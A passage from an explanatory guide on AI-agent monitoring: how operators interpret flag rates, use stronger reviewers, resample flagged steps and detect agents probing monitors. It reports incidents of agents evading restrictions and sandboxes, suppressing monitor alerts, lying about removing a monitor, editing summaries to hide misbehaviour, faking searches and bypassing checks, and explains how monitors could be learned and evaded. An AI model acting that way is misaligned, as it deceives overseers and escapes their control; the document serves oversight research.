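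The test can be affordable. Sun and colleagues report that one run of a leading agent on a task in their benchmark costs $3 to $10 on average. At that rate, running two agents five times each on 100 similar tasks would cost $3,000 to $10,000, plus the cost of the monitors and reviewers.

### Can the operator trust a stronger reviewer?

Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so operators have reason to want stronger reviewers. But a reviewer as capable as the agent may be no more trustworthy than the agent. It might even be the same model, which could deliberately approve its own harmful actions.

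Using the reviewer only for regrading reduces this risk, because the actions have already happened in a test environment and the reviewer cannot let anything through. Its grades could still lead the operator to believe that the flags were false alarms and that a higher threshold would be safe.

When the reviewer flags an action as harmful, it can identify the line of code or command responsible so that a person can check it. There may be nothing specific to check in an approval, so the operator needs people to examine a random sample of approved actions.

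People checking the reviewer's decisions need a fairly large sample. Suppose the reviewer clears 790 flagged actions, 10 of which are harmful. If people check 100 at random, they have about a 26% chance of seeing none of the 10. If they check 300, the chance is below 1%. This assumes they recognise harm when they see it, which is harder when they can't follow the agent's work either.

A more capable reviewer may also help less than the operator expects. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a much smaller verifier shrank as the models under review became stronger. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however capable the verifier was. Many false rejections occurred because the verifier had solved the problem incorrectly itself, so a reviewer may benefit more from test results or a record of what the action changed than from extra reasoning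 ability.

Asking the same reviewer several times also has limited value. Suppose half of an agent's harmful actions each have a 10% chance of passing a review and the other half each have a 95% chance, for an average of 52.5%. About 39% of the harmful actions would pass all five of five reviews, nearly all from the half the reviewer usually accepts. If each review instead had an independent 52.5% chance of accepting any harmful action, only about 4% would pass all five. A reviewer from another model family may miss different harmful actions, and Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found verification across families particularly effective.

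## When an agent keeps testing the checks: OpenAI's internal deployments

Regrading flagged actions one at a time can show which were harmful. To find out whether an agent is probing the checks, the operator has to look at how each attempt relates to earlier ones. Some of the best public evidence comes from OpenAI, which described in March and July 2026 what it found by monitoring its own coding agents.

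### A thousand alerts, many of them planned

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system OpenAI disclosed in March. After an agent's session ends, a language model reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and assigns a severity level to anything suspicious. In five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories, the complete records of agents' jobs. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 reached moderate severity.

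If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and each trajectory is one conversation, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 conversations. The rate for ordinary work was even lower, because many of the alerts (OpenAI did not say how many) came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI provoked misbehaviour to test its defences.

A developer's own tests can account for most of a count of rare events. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a month and ordinary work causes 100 alerts. The company's testers also run 200 sessions designed to set off the monitor, and 180 of them do, for a total of 280 alerts. If the testers run 600 sessions the next month, the monitor catches the same share, and ordinary work still causes 100 alerts, the total rises to 640. The alert rate more than doubles, even though the tests make up only 0.06% of sessions.

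The company can avoid this confusion by labelling test sessions in a record that neither the agent nor the monitor can read, and counting alerts from those sessions separately. It shouldn't discard these alerts, because the test sessions are the only ones in which it knows how many harmful actions took place. If the monitor used to catch 90% of the tests and now catches 60%, it has probably become less effective against the kind of behaviour being tested.

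OpenAI now runs such tests continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to break out of its restricted environments. Its traffic therefore always includes alerts from these tests, and their number may change when OpenAI adds a stronger model.

Tests can also cause unplanned alerts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. An operator who sees a burst of attempts on one task should check whether the task can be solved.

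An operator's instructions can have a similar effect. In one case from the March disclosure, an agent hit an access restriction and tried several ways around it before switching to a compliant approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. On one task, it was instructed to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could publish them. On another, after a check blocked it from obtaining other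 systems' private solutions, the model reworked its attempt so that it would get past the check.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, because steps that look acceptable one by one can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

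OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. The comparison is imperfect because the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

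A chart of interruptions during these months would be hard to interpret. The pause would have reduced interruptions to zero. The first version of the new monitor was deliberately conservative, so it probably interrupted a lot of harmless work after the restart, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. The extra training may also have reduced the number of attempts, but the chart could have looked the same if the model had instead learned to avoid the monitor.

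### Retrying, persisting and learning about the monitor

When an agent retries an action that a reviewer denied, it may have taken the denial for a technical error or a misunderstanding. It may have understood the refusal but be too intent on finishing its task to accept it. Or it may be trying to learn what the monitor lets through. All three count as probing in the sense used here, since even an innocent retry reveals something about the monitor, but they call for very different responses.

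Some repeated attempts come from automatic retries rather than from the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, advises against automatically retrying a blocked workflow. A program that did so could produce ten identical denials without the agent making any decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how common the different responses are. In one test, each run began just after Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, had denied a request and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older of the two models tested, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it went further and exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither.

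In another test, the obstacle was a warning or error from the working environment. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the usual safeguards, so the percentages don't measure how often the models do this in deployment.

In the Auto-review test, Sol made roughly 16 simple retries for each more serious attempt. If the serious attempts had doubled from 0.3% to 0.6% of runs while the retries stayed the same, the total would have risen only from 5% to 5.3%. An operator who counts repeated denials could therefore miss a large change in serious attempts.

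The operator can look for the following evidence in the records:

| Behaviour | Response to earlier denials | Is the denied outcome still the aim? | Likely reasoning, if recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith retry | Repeats the request or corrects an apparent error | Yes, until the agent understands the refusal | The denial was a fault or a misunderstanding |
| Persistence toward a task goal | Changes approach | Yes, until the task is done or a permitted route works | The task must be finished |
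| Deliberate learning about the monitor | Chooses the next attempt according to what the last one revealed | Not necessarily; some attempts may have no use for the task | What the monitor notices |

To test whether attempts depend on earlier denials, the operator can run the same task 1,000 times in an isolated environment and deny one harmless step in a random half of the runs. Suppose the agent later attempts something forbidden in 30 of the 500 runs with a denial and in five of the 500 without one. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the denial must have prompted most of the attempts. The result would be evidence against a fixed habit, but the agent could still be either persistent or learning about the monitor.

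To tell those two explanations apart, the operator has to look at what the attempts were for. In the March case, the agent eventually took a permitted route, which suggests that it was mainly trying to finish the task. If it had kept testing the restriction after finishing, deliberate learning would have been more likely.

An agent can also study a check to finish its task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their work was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. An operator therefore can't rule out deliberate learning just because an agent made a series of attempts to finish an ordinary task.

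Safeguards can remove some of this evidence. OpenAI points out that blocking an action limits what it can learn about what the model would have done otherwise. If the system ends a session at the first denial, the operator won't see whether the agent would have given up. Drawing more samples from the same point in a test environment can help show this.

The evidence may also be spread over a long job. NDTV Profit reports that when OpenAI's reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read the available transcripts from different stages of the job and reconstruct the order of events. Streaks of denials are a good place to start, because they are very rare when a reviewer's mistakes are independent.

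### What recorded reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and operators can store this text, often called a chain of thought. It can reveal a motive that the model's actions leave unclear. In the July case, the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check. Without those statements, its second attempt might have looked like an ordinary correction.

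But a model can act on a motive without writing it down. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Even when a model mentions oversight, the thought may not have caused what it did next. OpenAI uses another model to judge whether such thoughts influenced behaviour, but acknowledges that these judgments are interpretations of the text and don't establish a cause.

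An agent's account of its own work is weaker evidence than its reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the two October incidents mentioned in the first section. In one, the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, and it wrongly said it had not. OpenAI plans to use paired tests, repeated sampling and measurements of the models' internal activity to find out why the agents behaved this way.

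Agents also rely on their own summaries to continue long jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, GPT-5.6 Sol altered some of these summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misaligned behaviour. An operator should therefore keep the original record of commands and results where the agent can't edit it.

When a monitor relies on a model's reasoning, a fall in its flag rate may mean that the model misbehaves less or that its reasoning reveals less of the misbehaviour. OpenAI took the openings of 54,218 internal Codex tasks and had both Sol and Astra continue from the same points. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. If each of the 107 flags had been equally likely to go to either model, Astra would have been expected to receive about 54, with a standard deviation of about five, so the difference is unlikely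 to be due to chance.

However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this study from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have been less than half as good at catching Astra. The tests with denials and warnings suggest that Astra really does behave better, since they measured what the models did next. Still, some of the 53% reduction could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

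*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, calls fewer violations together with better concealment "exactly the scary combination". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges both changes, but says the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Those tests measured what Astra could do, which may be very different from what it does in ordinary work.

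An operator can run a second monitor that sees only the agent's actions. If flags based on reasoning halve while flags based on actions stay level, the agent has probably become less open about what it is doing.

### A rise followed by a fall

Successful probing tends to make the fallback rate rise and then fall. The table shows example figures for the hypothetical deployment from the first section, with a million actions a month and a false positive rate of 0.4%.

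| Stage | Harmful actions | Detection rate | Flags | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before probing | 100 | 83% | 4,083 | 17 |
| Early attempts | 1,100 | 83% | 4,909 | 187 |
| After learning | 1,100 | 5% | 4,051 | 1,045 |

The number of flags rises by 20% and then falls to slightly below its original level. By then the monitor misses about 60 times as many harmful actions as at the start, so somebody watching only the flags might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

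The rate can also return to normal for good reasons. A round of tests may have ended, the operator may have corrected a rule, or the developer may have trained the model to accept refusals. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions can help distinguish these cases from successful probing. In the example, a 5% sample would contain about one missed harmful action before the probing and about 52 after it.

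The operator should also ask how the agent could have learned. Within a long session, the agent can see the denials it has received. To carry what it learned into another session, it needs stored notes, shared files, contact with other agents or further training. If thousands of short, separate sessions show a fall and none of these routes exists, learning is an unlikely explanation.

Alerts can also disappear because they aren't delivered. In the other October incident, the monitor kept recording findings, but the agents had stopped its alerts from reaching people. An operator can detect this by comparing the number of findings the monitor records with the number of alerts people receive.

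### How much suspicion probing deserves

thezvi, the newsletter of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the case for treating repeated attempts as serious from the start. If a capable model can keep trying without consequences and see what the system flags, it will eventually find something that passes. Mowshowitz approves of monitoring as one layer of defence but objects that OpenAI's new safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the model's motive for making them. On this view, an operator who waits for proof of deliberate learning gives the agent more chances to learn.

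One reason to treat deliberate probing as rare is that most investigated flags have had more ordinary causes. OpenAI found no evidence in its March data that agents had motives beyond the assigned task. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI's highest severity level, for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, has only been triggered by mistake or in artificial tests. An operator who sees that level for the first time should check whether a colleague is testing the monitor.

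How reassuring those zeros are depends on the detection rate, which OpenAI says it can't yet measure confidently on real traffic. If the monitor catches half of all scheming conversations, seeing none makes it unlikely that there were more than four. If it catches only 1%, there could easily have been 300. (In both cases, the limit is the number at which the monitor would have about a 5% chance of catching none.)

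An operator can have good reason to check early for deliberate probing even if it is unlikely. Suppose probing causes 2% of unexplained rises, and missing a real case would do as much damage as losing 1,000 days of work. The expected loss is then 20 days, which justifies spending one day reading the repeated denials if doing so would probably expose the problem. It doesn't justify a pause that would lose 500 days of work. But if the denials show an agent repeatedly changing its approach to reach a result the reviewer has refused, and the operator now puts the probability of probing at 60%, the expected loss rises to 600 days, which justifies the pause.

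## What repeated sampling adds to the evidence

A session's record contains only what the agent did, but the language model behind it could often have done something else. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and usually picks among them at random, so the same instructions, files and earlier steps can lead to a safe command in one sample and a suspicious one in another.

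Resampling at the flagged step lets the operator count how many further outputs the monitor also flags. With deferral, the trusted model's step may prove that a safe route existed, but it doesn't show how often the untrusted model would have repeated the flagged action.

### Counting flags in four more samples

Suppose a flag is caused either by the context, meaning something about the situation or the monitor makes flags likely, or by an isolated event, meaning the original output was unusual. The monitor flags each new sample with probability 0.8 if the cause is the context and 0.02 if it is isolated. Both probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats the samples as independent given the cause.

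If the cause is in the context, the probability that four more samples all come back without flags is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the cause is isolated, that probability is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%. Four clean samples therefore favour the isolated cause by about 576 to 1.

| Flags in four samples | Probability if context | Probability if isolated | Cause favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 92.2% | Isolated, 576 to 1 |
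| 1 | 2.6% | 7.5% | Isolated, 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.23% | Context, 67 to 1 |
| 3 | 41.0% | 0.003% | Context, 13,000 to 1 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.00002% | Context, 2.6 million to 1 |

The operator has to combine these ratios with how common each cause is. If nine in ten flags come from the context, four clean samples still make the isolated cause 64 times as likely as the context. With one flag in four samples, the context is still about 3 times as likely as the isolated cause, and the operator should draw more samples.

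The table also leaves out cases between the two causes, such as a model that would take the flagged step in 30% of draws. That model would produce four clean samples 24% of the time, so four clean samples favour the isolated cause over this intermediate case by only about 4 to 1. Twenty would favour it by more than 800 to 1.

An isolated cause can still matter. If an agent meets 10,000 similar situations a month and takes a harmful step in 2% of them, it will take 200 harmful steps a month.

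### When most samples draw a flag

The operator should read the samples as well as count them. If their actions are quite different and the monitor flags them all, the monitor is probably reacting to something they share, such as an alarming file earlier in the conversation. If nearly all of them contain the same action, the task may require it or the model may strongly favour it. Running the trusted model from the same point can help distinguish these two explanations, because if the task requires the action, both models should tend to take it. A stronger reviewer can then judge whether the action was harmful.

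A high share of flagged samples does not clear the agent, because the context includes the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions. If the agent settled on a harmful plan 20 steps ago, most samples will carry on with it. Aditya and Gerson found a related effect in DeepSeek R1 when they investigated the motives behind several models' suspicious behaviour. They had constructed the model's previous behaviour for the test, and they traced one case of deception to its tendency to stay consistent with that behaviour.

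The operator can find where such a problem began by resampling from earlier points. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models after an incident, suggests a kind of binary search for long sessions. In a session of 64 steps, the operator first reruns the agent from the end of step 32. If the new runs still usually end in the flagged action, the cause lies in the first 32 steps; otherwise it came later. Halving the range each time narrows it to a single step in about six rounds.

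If the search ends at a step where the agent opened a file, the operator should look at the file. If it ends at one of the agent's decisions, the operator can resample it to see how often the agent makes the same choice. The method assumes a single turning point, and restarting from an early step takes a lot of compute because the agent has to redo most of the work.

### The share of resampled cases that end in deferral

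A system can combine the two fallbacks by drawing up to four more samples and deferring to the trusted model only if the monitor flags all of them. With the probabilities above, the system defers in 41% of cases where the context caused the first flag and in almost none of the isolated cases. The share of resampled cases that end in deferral is therefore a rough measure of how many flags come from the context.

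Suppose the system resamples 4,000 cases in a month, and 1,000 of them have a context cause. About 410 cases, or 10%, will end in deferral. The next month, the number of resampled cases doubles to 8,000.

| Cause of the extra 4,000 cases | Deferrals | Share ending in deferral |
|---|---|---|
| All isolated | 410 | 5% |
| Same mix as before | 819 | 10% |
| All from the context | 2,048 | 26% |

The resampling rate doubles in every row. In the top row, an operator who watched only deferrals would see no change, although twice as many outputs were flagged.

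A rising share suggests a new kind of task, a changed monitor or an agent that is following a plan. A falling share suggests more one-off outputs, which could come from a setting that makes the model's choices more random or from rare deliberate misbehaviour, so a low share doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

The share of cases that end in deferral also depends on how many samples the system draws. With one further sample instead of four, 21.5% of the first month's cases would have ended in deferral. Operators should keep the number of samples fixed, or recalculate old figures when they change it.

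In a live system, it usually makes sense to stop at the first clean sample because the agent can then continue. But one clean sample favours the isolated cause by only 4.9 to 1. The operator can still draw all four samples in a test environment for a random selection of cases.

### When a flagged output is incriminating

If the monitor flags only the original output, the operator has to judge from its content whether it was accidental or deliberate. A garbled command that deletes the wrong folder looks accidental, while a working command that sends passwords to an outside address, with a comment calling it a routine backup, looks deliberate.

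*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, where the system knew it was violating the user's intent and did so anyway, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. These cases were chosen to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often such explanations are right, but it does suggest what to check.

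A violation is more suspicious when the model readily produces harmless alternatives. If 19 of 20 samples finish the task without breaking a rule, the task did not force the violation and the model was able to avoid it. However, a model that makes careless errors 5% of the time could produce the same count.

The operator can tell a careless error from a motive by changing the situation and checking whether the rate changes as it would if the model had that motive. The essay describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a code change, but a type checker blocked it because the code already had many errors. The model bypassed the checker in 13% of runs instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which fits a tendency to avoid effort better than random error.

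They then tested whether the model would hide the shortcut by choosing a review too narrow to catch it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned, however, that the model might have missed the opportunity or recognised the test.

A deviation is also more suspicious if it does nothing for the task, as when an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake copies passwords. But it may be innocent if the model misunderstood its situation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted defamatory material about the company in the real ones. The model had treated the planted text as an attack, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks, but its behavior at first looked like deception to protect Anthropic.

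The case against an agent is stronger if the same deviation recurs in unrelated contexts, such as payroll, web design and database repair, because one confusing file cannot explain every instance. But a habit from training or a systematic error by the monitor would also recur. The essay reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. According to the essay, continued cheating would have been more concerning.

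Editing a context can mislead an operator who changes only one thing at a time. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client, according to an internal document, used its product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning for the investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when they removed the ethical content, to about 3% when they removed several factors together, and to 0% when they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

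Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several stronger factors had been removed. The reason the model gave most often was not the one with the largest effect. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same kind of investigation, requires several independent experiments to agree before accepting an explanation, because nobody can look up the model's true motive.

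Repeated-sampling experiments, like replays of stored traffic, need complete records of the incident. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR said independent researchers would need to run the models involved themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

### Calculator hacking

The operator can also draw one new output in each of many contexts. OpenAI uses this method to predict how a model will behave before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how it works:

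1. They take real ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. An automated audit searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model grades them for known kinds.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The only new kind of misalignment it identified was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers ran this analysis after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, but they found that the audit would have caught the behaviour before release.

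OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that realistic contexts can bring out behaviour absent from the original conversations. An operator can therefore look for a new agent's habits by running it on contexts from the old agent's records.

Calculator hacking has all three incriminating signs, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan than they might suggest. Most responses did not include it, a pretended search does not help someone who wants a sum, and it recurred across unrelated conversations. OpenAI nevertheless classes it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored. Such a habit is still a form of deception that a developer should correct.

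One response per conversation is enough to estimate an overall rate, but not to show how the behaviour is distributed across conversations. A rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every conversation carries a 0.1% risk, or that one conversation in 1,000 triggers the behaviour every time. Drawing ten more responses in each flagged conversation would distinguish these possibilities, since the expected number of repeats is 0.01 in the first case and ten in the second.

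Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of regenerated ones and nearly all traditional evaluations as tests.

The method still made a large error on calculator hacking itself. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2.

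### Old and new models in the same contexts

After an upgrade, a higher flag rate may come from the new agent or from new work. The operator can hold the work constant by running both agents from the same points, stored before the upgrade. Suppose the rate was 0.4% before the upgrade and 0.8% after it. If, from those points, the rate is 0.8% for the new agent and 0.4% for the old one, the new agent is the likely cause. If the rate is 0.4% for both, the operator should look at what has changed in the work.

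The method worked well for one of OpenAI's categories, misstating or inventing tool results. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 responses. When GPT-5.4 regenerated responses in GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 198, and after GPT-5.4's release it was 207. New users or new kinds of questions cannot have caused the increase from 65 to 198, because GPT-5.4 was responding to the same conversations.

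But the 65 came from real use and the 198 from a simulation, and simulation alone can change a rate. A fair comparison uses regenerated responses from both models. thezvi, writing about a later release in *GPT 5.5*, judged its behaviour about even overall with regenerated responses from GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect of the simulation by having GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations and comparing them with its original responses. To measure the effect of changed traffic, they compared those regenerated responses with ones GPT-5.4 generated in GPT-5.2's conversations. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

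Coding agents are harder to simulate because a single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause damage. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra material, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

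OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) applies this to coding work inside the company. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continued the same sessions, and a monitor rated the results from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all of the additional misalignment was of low severity. Both models had a rate of 0.01% at level 3, and neither reached level 4.

OpenAI then grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and what the model had done wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. This list is more useful than a higher flag rate because each item suggests a specific correction. All three patterns look more like overeagerness than an attempt to test the monitor.

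Running both models in the same contexts also helps avoid mistaking ordinary fluctuations for an effect of the new model. For the typical category in OpenAI's ChatGPT data, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions and other settings during these periods, so some of the variation was not due to traffic. An operator who sees a small rise just after an upgrade should check how much the rate varied in the past while the agent stayed the same.

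Outsiders can make a rougher comparison with public data. OpenAI had five of its models write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues found that in 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would behave better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Where more samples can mislead

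More draws raise the chance of at least one flag, just as longer sessions do. If each draw has a 1% chance of being flagged, five independent draws have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one flag. An operator who switches from one output per step to five, and counts a step as flagged if any of its outputs is flagged, will record almost five times as many flagged steps even though the agent hasn't changed. To keep the figures comparable, the operator should report the rate for the first output separately.

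Taking more samples also does not correct the monitor's blind spots. If the monitor does not recognise a certain kind of theft, it will miss that theft in 500 samples as readily as in five. A person or a second monitor should examine some of the samples the monitor passed, especially before the operator treats them as proof that the original was a fluke. Always keeping the least suspicious sample can also hide a problem, because a low score may only mean that the monitor missed the harm.

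Regenerating a single response also works less well for agents, because the new model starts from steps the old model took and never reaches the situations its own earlier choices would have created. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a chat, but this is only weak evidence that regenerating one response is enough for an agent whose harmful plan might take 50 steps.

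Samples are likely to miss very rare behaviour. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky contexts more heavily and then correcting for the extra samples. For example, an operator could draw 50 times as many samples from work on live servers as from other work, and count each flag there as one-fiftieth of a flag when estimating the overall rate. This finds rare failures faster if the operator has guessed correctly where they occur, but it can't find a failure that depends on a tool or permission missing from all the stored contexts.

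## Dividing one rise among several causes

Between two measurements of a fallback rate, the agent may have taken on new work, the developer may have upgraded the model, and somebody may have changed the threshold. If the rate rose, the operator has to work out how much of the rise each change caused.

The table compares the four explanations and a software fault on five tests from earlier sections. In the replay, the operator runs recent traffic through the old monitor and threshold. If two causes have the same wording in a column, that test does not distinguish them.

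| Cause (example) | Task mix | Replay with old settings | Stronger reviewer | Four more samples | Earlier denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed work (sepsis alerts in 2020) | Changed | Rise remains | Clears most extra flags | Monitor flags most | No effect |
| Wider capability gap (weak models judging strong models' answers) | Same | Rise remains | Clears most extra flags | Monitor flags most | No effect |
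| Threshold (Claude Fable 5's classifiers) | Same | Rise disappears | Clears most extra flags | Monitor flags some | No effect |
| Agent testing the monitor (OpenAI's long-running model) | Same | Rise remains | Confirms many extra flags | Monitor flags few, or most if the agent has a plan | More attempts after a denial |
| Software fault (Cloudflare's bot scores) | Same | Rise disappears | Clears most extra flags | Monitor flags most | No effect |

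There are exceptions. If new work brings real harm, the reviewer would confirm many of the extra flags. Later fallbacks can also depend on earlier ones when no agent is testing anything, such as when the agent is repairing the trusted model's mistakes or when a company counts strikes against an account. The published accounts of these cases don't report all five tests, so each case illustrates its row but doesn't confirm every cell.

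Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had a software fault on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot detector. Part of the network then gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have seen many false positives. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the trouble came and went as the system produced good and bad copies of the file. Most traffic recovered after they restored an earlier copy.

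A replay alone cannot distinguish a fault like this from a moved threshold, because the old settings bring back the old rate in both cases. Comparing the raw scores does distinguish them, because Cloudflare's fault changed the scores and moving a threshold would not have.

Changed work and a wider capability gap differ only in the first column, and the task mix can look unchanged if its categories are too broad. The operator can tell the two causes apart by running the old and new agents on the same tasks.

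### A rise from 1.0% to 3.0%

In this invented example, a company's agents take 100,000 actions in March and 100,000 in June. The monitor flags 1.0% of them in March and 3.0% in June. Between those months, the company gives the agents more infrastructure work, upgrades the model and lowers the threshold for flagging.

In March, 80% of the actions were routine, and the monitor flagged 0.5% of those. The other 20% were infrastructure work, with a flag rate of 3%. By June the mix was 60% routine and 40% infrastructure. The operator changes one thing at a time:

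| Step | Flag rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| March as recorded | 1.0% | |
| March's flag rates with June's mix | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Old model on June's tasks, old threshold | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| New model on June's tasks, old threshold | 2.2% | 0.6 |
| New model on June's tasks, new threshold | 3.0% | 0.8 |

The first step needs only arithmetic (0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.5%). For the next two, the operator runs each model on June's tasks in an isolated environment with fallbacks turned off. For the last step, the operator applies the new threshold to scores it already has.

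The additional 0.1 points in the second step come from tasks harder than March's of the same type. The new model adds 0.6 points, and the lower threshold adds 0.8.

The last row also works as a check. If the test gave 3.0% but the live system had recorded 3.8%, something outside the calculation would be adding flags, such as a logging fault or repairs to the trusted model's work.

The effect of the change in mix has to be subtracted first because it can hide changes in the rates within each type of work. In an example from *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the success rate rose from 80% to 90% at one data centre and from 50% to 55% at another, but the overall rate fell from 71% to 67% because the weaker centre was handling a much larger share of the requests than before. Similarly, if the company's flag rates had fallen to 0.4% for routine work and 2.5% for infrastructure,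 June's mix would still have raised the overall rate from 1.0% to 1.24%.

### Regrading the new model's share

The 0.6 points attributed to the new model could come from a wider capability gap or from worse behaviour. To find out which, a stronger reviewer regrades the flags that both models received on June's tasks at the old threshold.

| Per 100,000 actions | Old model | New model | Difference |
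|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,600 | 2,200 | 600 |
| Cleared by the reviewer | 1,580 | 2,080 | 500 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 20 | 120 | 100 |

The reviewer clears 500 of the 600 extra flags per 100,000 actions, or 0.5 of the 0.6 percentage points. The monitor probably raised those flags because it misinterpreted the new model's harmless work. People need to read the other 100 actions, but nobody can tell which of the 120 confirmed actions are the extra ones, so people should read all 120 and compare them with the old model's 20.

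It helps if the reviewer grades how explicitly the user asked for an action as well as how severe the harm was. When Anthropic used a model to regrade flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, the model gave each session a separate score for each. In the example, the score for explicitness would separate an agent that deleted a database on request from one that did so on its own initiative.

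The reviewer's grades do not establish a motive. To establish one, the operator has to check whether the confirmed actions followed earlier denials, and also draw more samples from the same points.

### Why the order matters

The operator could have made the same changes in a different order and got different shares. To see this, treat June's mix and its harder tasks as a single change, "tasks", which added 0.6 points. There are then three changes and eight possible combinations:

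| Tasks | Model | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Old | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| March | New | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| June | Old | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| June | New | 2.2% | 3.0% |

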